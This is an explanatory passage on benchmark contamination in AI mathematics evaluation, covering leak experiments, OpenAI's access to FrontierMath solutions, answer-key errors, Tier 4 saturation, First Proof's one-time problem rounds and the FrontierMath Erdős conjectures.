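A frontier model's training data can exceed a trillion tokens. The 344M model's score had jumped when test problems made up 2% of its training data. If the effect depends on that share, a model trained on a trillion tokens would need 20 billion tokens of test problems, or about 14,000 copies of MATH's test set, to show the same jump.

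Some evidence supports counting copies of a test as a share of the training data. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed and added up to 16 times as much training text, heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the test, while clean ones improved. But larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, even though those copies were a smaller share of their training data. A frontier model is thousands of times larger than any of theirs, so neither 100 nor 14,000 is a usable estimate.

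The effect of a leak also depends on when it happens. Accidental leaks usually happen early, when a model trains on web pages, and much other training follows. Schaeffer and colleagues later fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems. Models that had trained on more than 10 copies of the test became worse at predicting it. Most of these models became better at predicting problems with changed numbers, so they were learning some mathematics while forgetting the leaked text.

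In the fine-tuning experiments, the leak came near the end of training, so little further training followed to dilute its effect. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the effect of an accidental leak, but they fairly represent a developer who trains on a benchmark late and on purpose. Later training doesn't always remove the advantage. After Wang and colleagues gave their leaked and clean Qwen models a short round of reinforcement learning on other problems, the leaked model's average lead across the six benchmarks shrank from 9 points to 5.

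A frontier model can also benefit from a leaked benchmark in ways that a 344M model can't. The small models had to recite a solution to its end because they couldn't continue on their own. A strong model might remember only the key idea and work out the rest, so long solutions, new wording and a high temperature would do less to keep it from benefiting. But it needs such help on far fewer problems. Measuring the net effect on its score directly would mean training a frontier model twice, once with the benchmark and once without, and none of these teams worked near that scale.

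## Research-level problems that are withheld or unpublished

Some benchmark owners try to prevent leaks by keeping problems or answers private, since nobody is likely to train a frontier model twice just to measure a leak. The hardest mathematics tests are often withheld this way, so it is easy to think their difficulty protects them when the protection comes from secrecy. Easier problems can also be withheld, as GSM1k's grade-school problems were.

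### Who can see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-known withheld mathematics benchmark. It consists of hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). The leading models at first solved less than 2% of the problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate mathematics to questions an early doctoral student might explore.

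In July 2025, Epoch AI added the 50 problems of Tier 4. Most of the contributors were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The answer is often a single whole number, so the problems' difficulty would do little to protect the benchmark if the solutions leaked.

OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 FrontierMath problems and has access to them and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The exception was a set of 50, then still in preparation, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. When Epoch AI announced the partnership, around the launch of OpenAI's o3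 model, it didn't mention OpenAI's access to the solutions.

The arrangement drew complaints on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. It added that OpenAI fully supported the holdout set, and that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

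The holdout set makes it possible to look for inflation. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Only Epoch AI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
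| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect from a leak. By the earlier formula, the model could have produced this gap by recalling the answers to 17% of the problems it couldn't otherwise solve. But the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 points, and the two groups of problems may not be equally hard. On Tier 4, the model did worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

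Results from a company without the solutions are more convincing. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on a corrected version of the benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Only OpenAI has access to the solutions, so a model can evidently score very highly without its developer having them.

Questions can't be fully withheld when testing a closed model, because they must be sent to its developer's servers. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download and run, by using another company's servers. Keeping the solutions private still offers some protection, because a developer that records the questions has to work out the answers.

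### Faulty problems as a third cause of low scores

A model can also score badly because the benchmark contains errors. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had an error. OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to QbitAI, and Epoch AI began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed.

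The revised version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June 2026. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

Epoch AI had already found one such error in a public sample problem. The problem was misworded, and several models correctly answered the question as printed (281,718,171,540) but got no credit because the reference answer was for the question the author had meant to ask.

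Suppose that the scoring program rejects the right answer on a share $e$ of the problems, and that these are about as hard as the rest. Without any leaks, a model that can solve a share $s$ of the problems then scores

$$\text{observed accuracy} = (1 - e)\,s$$

The audit corrected or removed 19 of Tier 4's 50 problems. If all 19 faults had this effect, $e$ was 0.38, and even a perfect solver would have scored 62%. A model able to solve 70% of the problems would have scored about 43%. The faults would therefore have made the problems look harder than they were.

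This may have misled an earlier forecast. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 up to 32 times. The share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. All models together had solved 57%. The audit later left 57% of the problems in these tiers unchanged. The match is probably a coincidence, since models hadn't necessarily solved every sound problem, but a faulty answer key does produce this kind of plateau, because trying again doesn't help when the right answer earns no credit.

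The errors also provide an indirect check on whether OpenAI's access led to memorization. A model that had memorized the faulty solutions would have received credit for their wrong answers and lost it after the corrections. Epoch AI found instead that all the models' scores rose and their rankings stayed similar. This is mild evidence against widespread memorization, though a model's total could rise even if it lost credit on a few problems. Counting how often each model had given the old wrong answers would be a better test.

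### Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6%

These are some of the best scores on Tier 4 since its launch:

| Date | Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The corrected version has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means that it missed one. It solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Later that month GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%, according to the *FrontierMath Tier 4* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results.

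The corrections explain only part of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 original private problems. Even if it kept credit for all 18, gained credit for all 12 corrected problems, and had failed every problem that was removed, its score would have been 30 of 41, or 73%. Claude Fable 5 scored 15 points higher than that three months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 24 points higher.

Some early scores were low for practical reasons. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, but connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out.

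A score of 5% shows what the models of the day could do with a particular budget and answer key, but not how quickly later models will improve. Many people nevertheless took the early scores as a sign of how long the problems would last. The mathematician Terence Tao thought that the hardest of the original three tiers might resist AI for several years, and Epoch AI wrote that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Models had solved all of Tier 4 within 14 months.

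An early low score does still limit how much a model can have recalled, as with GPT-2 on MATH.

### First Proof: unpublished problems used once

The longer a benchmark stays in use, the more time its problems have to leak. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead uses ten new problems in each round. Its contributors solved them during their own research but haven't published the proofs. The organisers run the AI systems themselves, have experts grade the results, and then publish everything.

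In the October 2026 round, all testing took place between 2 and 5 October, with 24 hours for each system and no human help. Thirty reviewers graded the anonymized proofs on 8 and 9 October, and the problems and solutions went online on 14 October, according to First Proof (2026). A company could record the questions as its model received them but had no time to train a new model on them. This protection would work equally well for easy problems. It ends when the problems are published, as in a public contest, so each round can serve as a clean test only once.

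The highest-scoring system in October was ProofCouncil, software built around GPT-6 Astra that calls AI models many times and checks their work. The number of problems solved rose by two from the June round, both for ProofCouncil and for OpenAI's model on its own:

| System | June 2026 | October 2026 | Cost in June | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $3,200 | $1,888 |
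| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $117 | $36 |

The June results are slightly uncertain. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, puts the best system at six or seven and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at four or five. The graders accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline.

The systems probably did improve, since OpenAI had released a much stronger model between the two rounds, but these scores alone are weak evidence of it. The rounds used different problems, and nobody has shown that they were equally hard. The October round also introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. Even without these changes, a system with an 80% chance of solving each problem would get 7 or fewer out of 10 about a third of the time, and 9 or 10 slightly more often. Testing the newer system on the June problems wouldn't give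 strong evidence either, because they are now public.

Howlett reports that the systems are particularly good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new places. In one proof, a system used a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. Nobody had published a solution, but the methods needed for one were available.

### FrontierMath Erdős: public problems without solutions

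A third way to prevent leaks is to use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were unsolved, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult. The problems are entirely public, but this does no harm as long as no solutions exist.

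A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but 0% on FrontierMath Erdős. Contamination can hardly explain the gap, since Anthropic didn't have Tier 4's solutions. The Erdős problems are harder, and they also require proofs in Lean. A proof that takes a few pages in ordinary mathematical writing can be enormous in Lean if it relies on results that nobody has yet translated. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an 18-page AI-generated proof for one Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

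The 3% also depends on the budget. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of these solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931.

Difficulty offers some protection in this benchmark, because a solution can't leak before someone finds it, but that protection may not last long. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's project page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), no model Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so none had trained on these solutions.

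Once a problem is solved, later models may train on the solution. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. That should keep the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will tend to be the hardest. A future model could therefore score lower on them than GPT-6 Astra did on the full set and still be better at mathematics.

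### Where recall ends

An open problem has no published solution to memorize, but the mathematics needed to solve it may be in print. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's description of a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in ways that can count as genuine research. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques.

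The distinction between recall and practice also applies to research-level problems. Knowing a theorem or technique is part of a model's skill because it helps with many problems, whereas a memorized solution helps with only one. Mathematicians learn theorems from papers too, and this isn't considered cheating. Epoch AI gives models 476,000 mathematics papers, dated up to 2022, to use while they work on the Erdős problems.

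GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding and applying an obscure result is a research skill, but the solution is poor evidence that the model could have done the work the author meant to test. Keeping the problem private couldn't have prevented this, because the preprint had been public for years before the author wrote the problem.

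GPT-6 Astra's solution to Erdős problem 126 appears to rely less on recall. The problem concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that for $n$ numbers, the count of primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Erdős asked whether it must grow faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, using only elementary methods. It solved the problem in all four attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom believe, after a first look, that these contain three distinct arguments. One would expect the same argument each time if the model were reproducing a proof from its training data.

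Only experts can judge how much of a proof is new, and they need to know which earlier work it draws on. AI systems often don't provide this information. In the October round of First Proof, reviewers found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five Erdős solutions. The problem concerns how many connections a network can have without containing a given pattern. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and Adamczewski and Bloom expect it will take some time to work out how the new proof relates to them.
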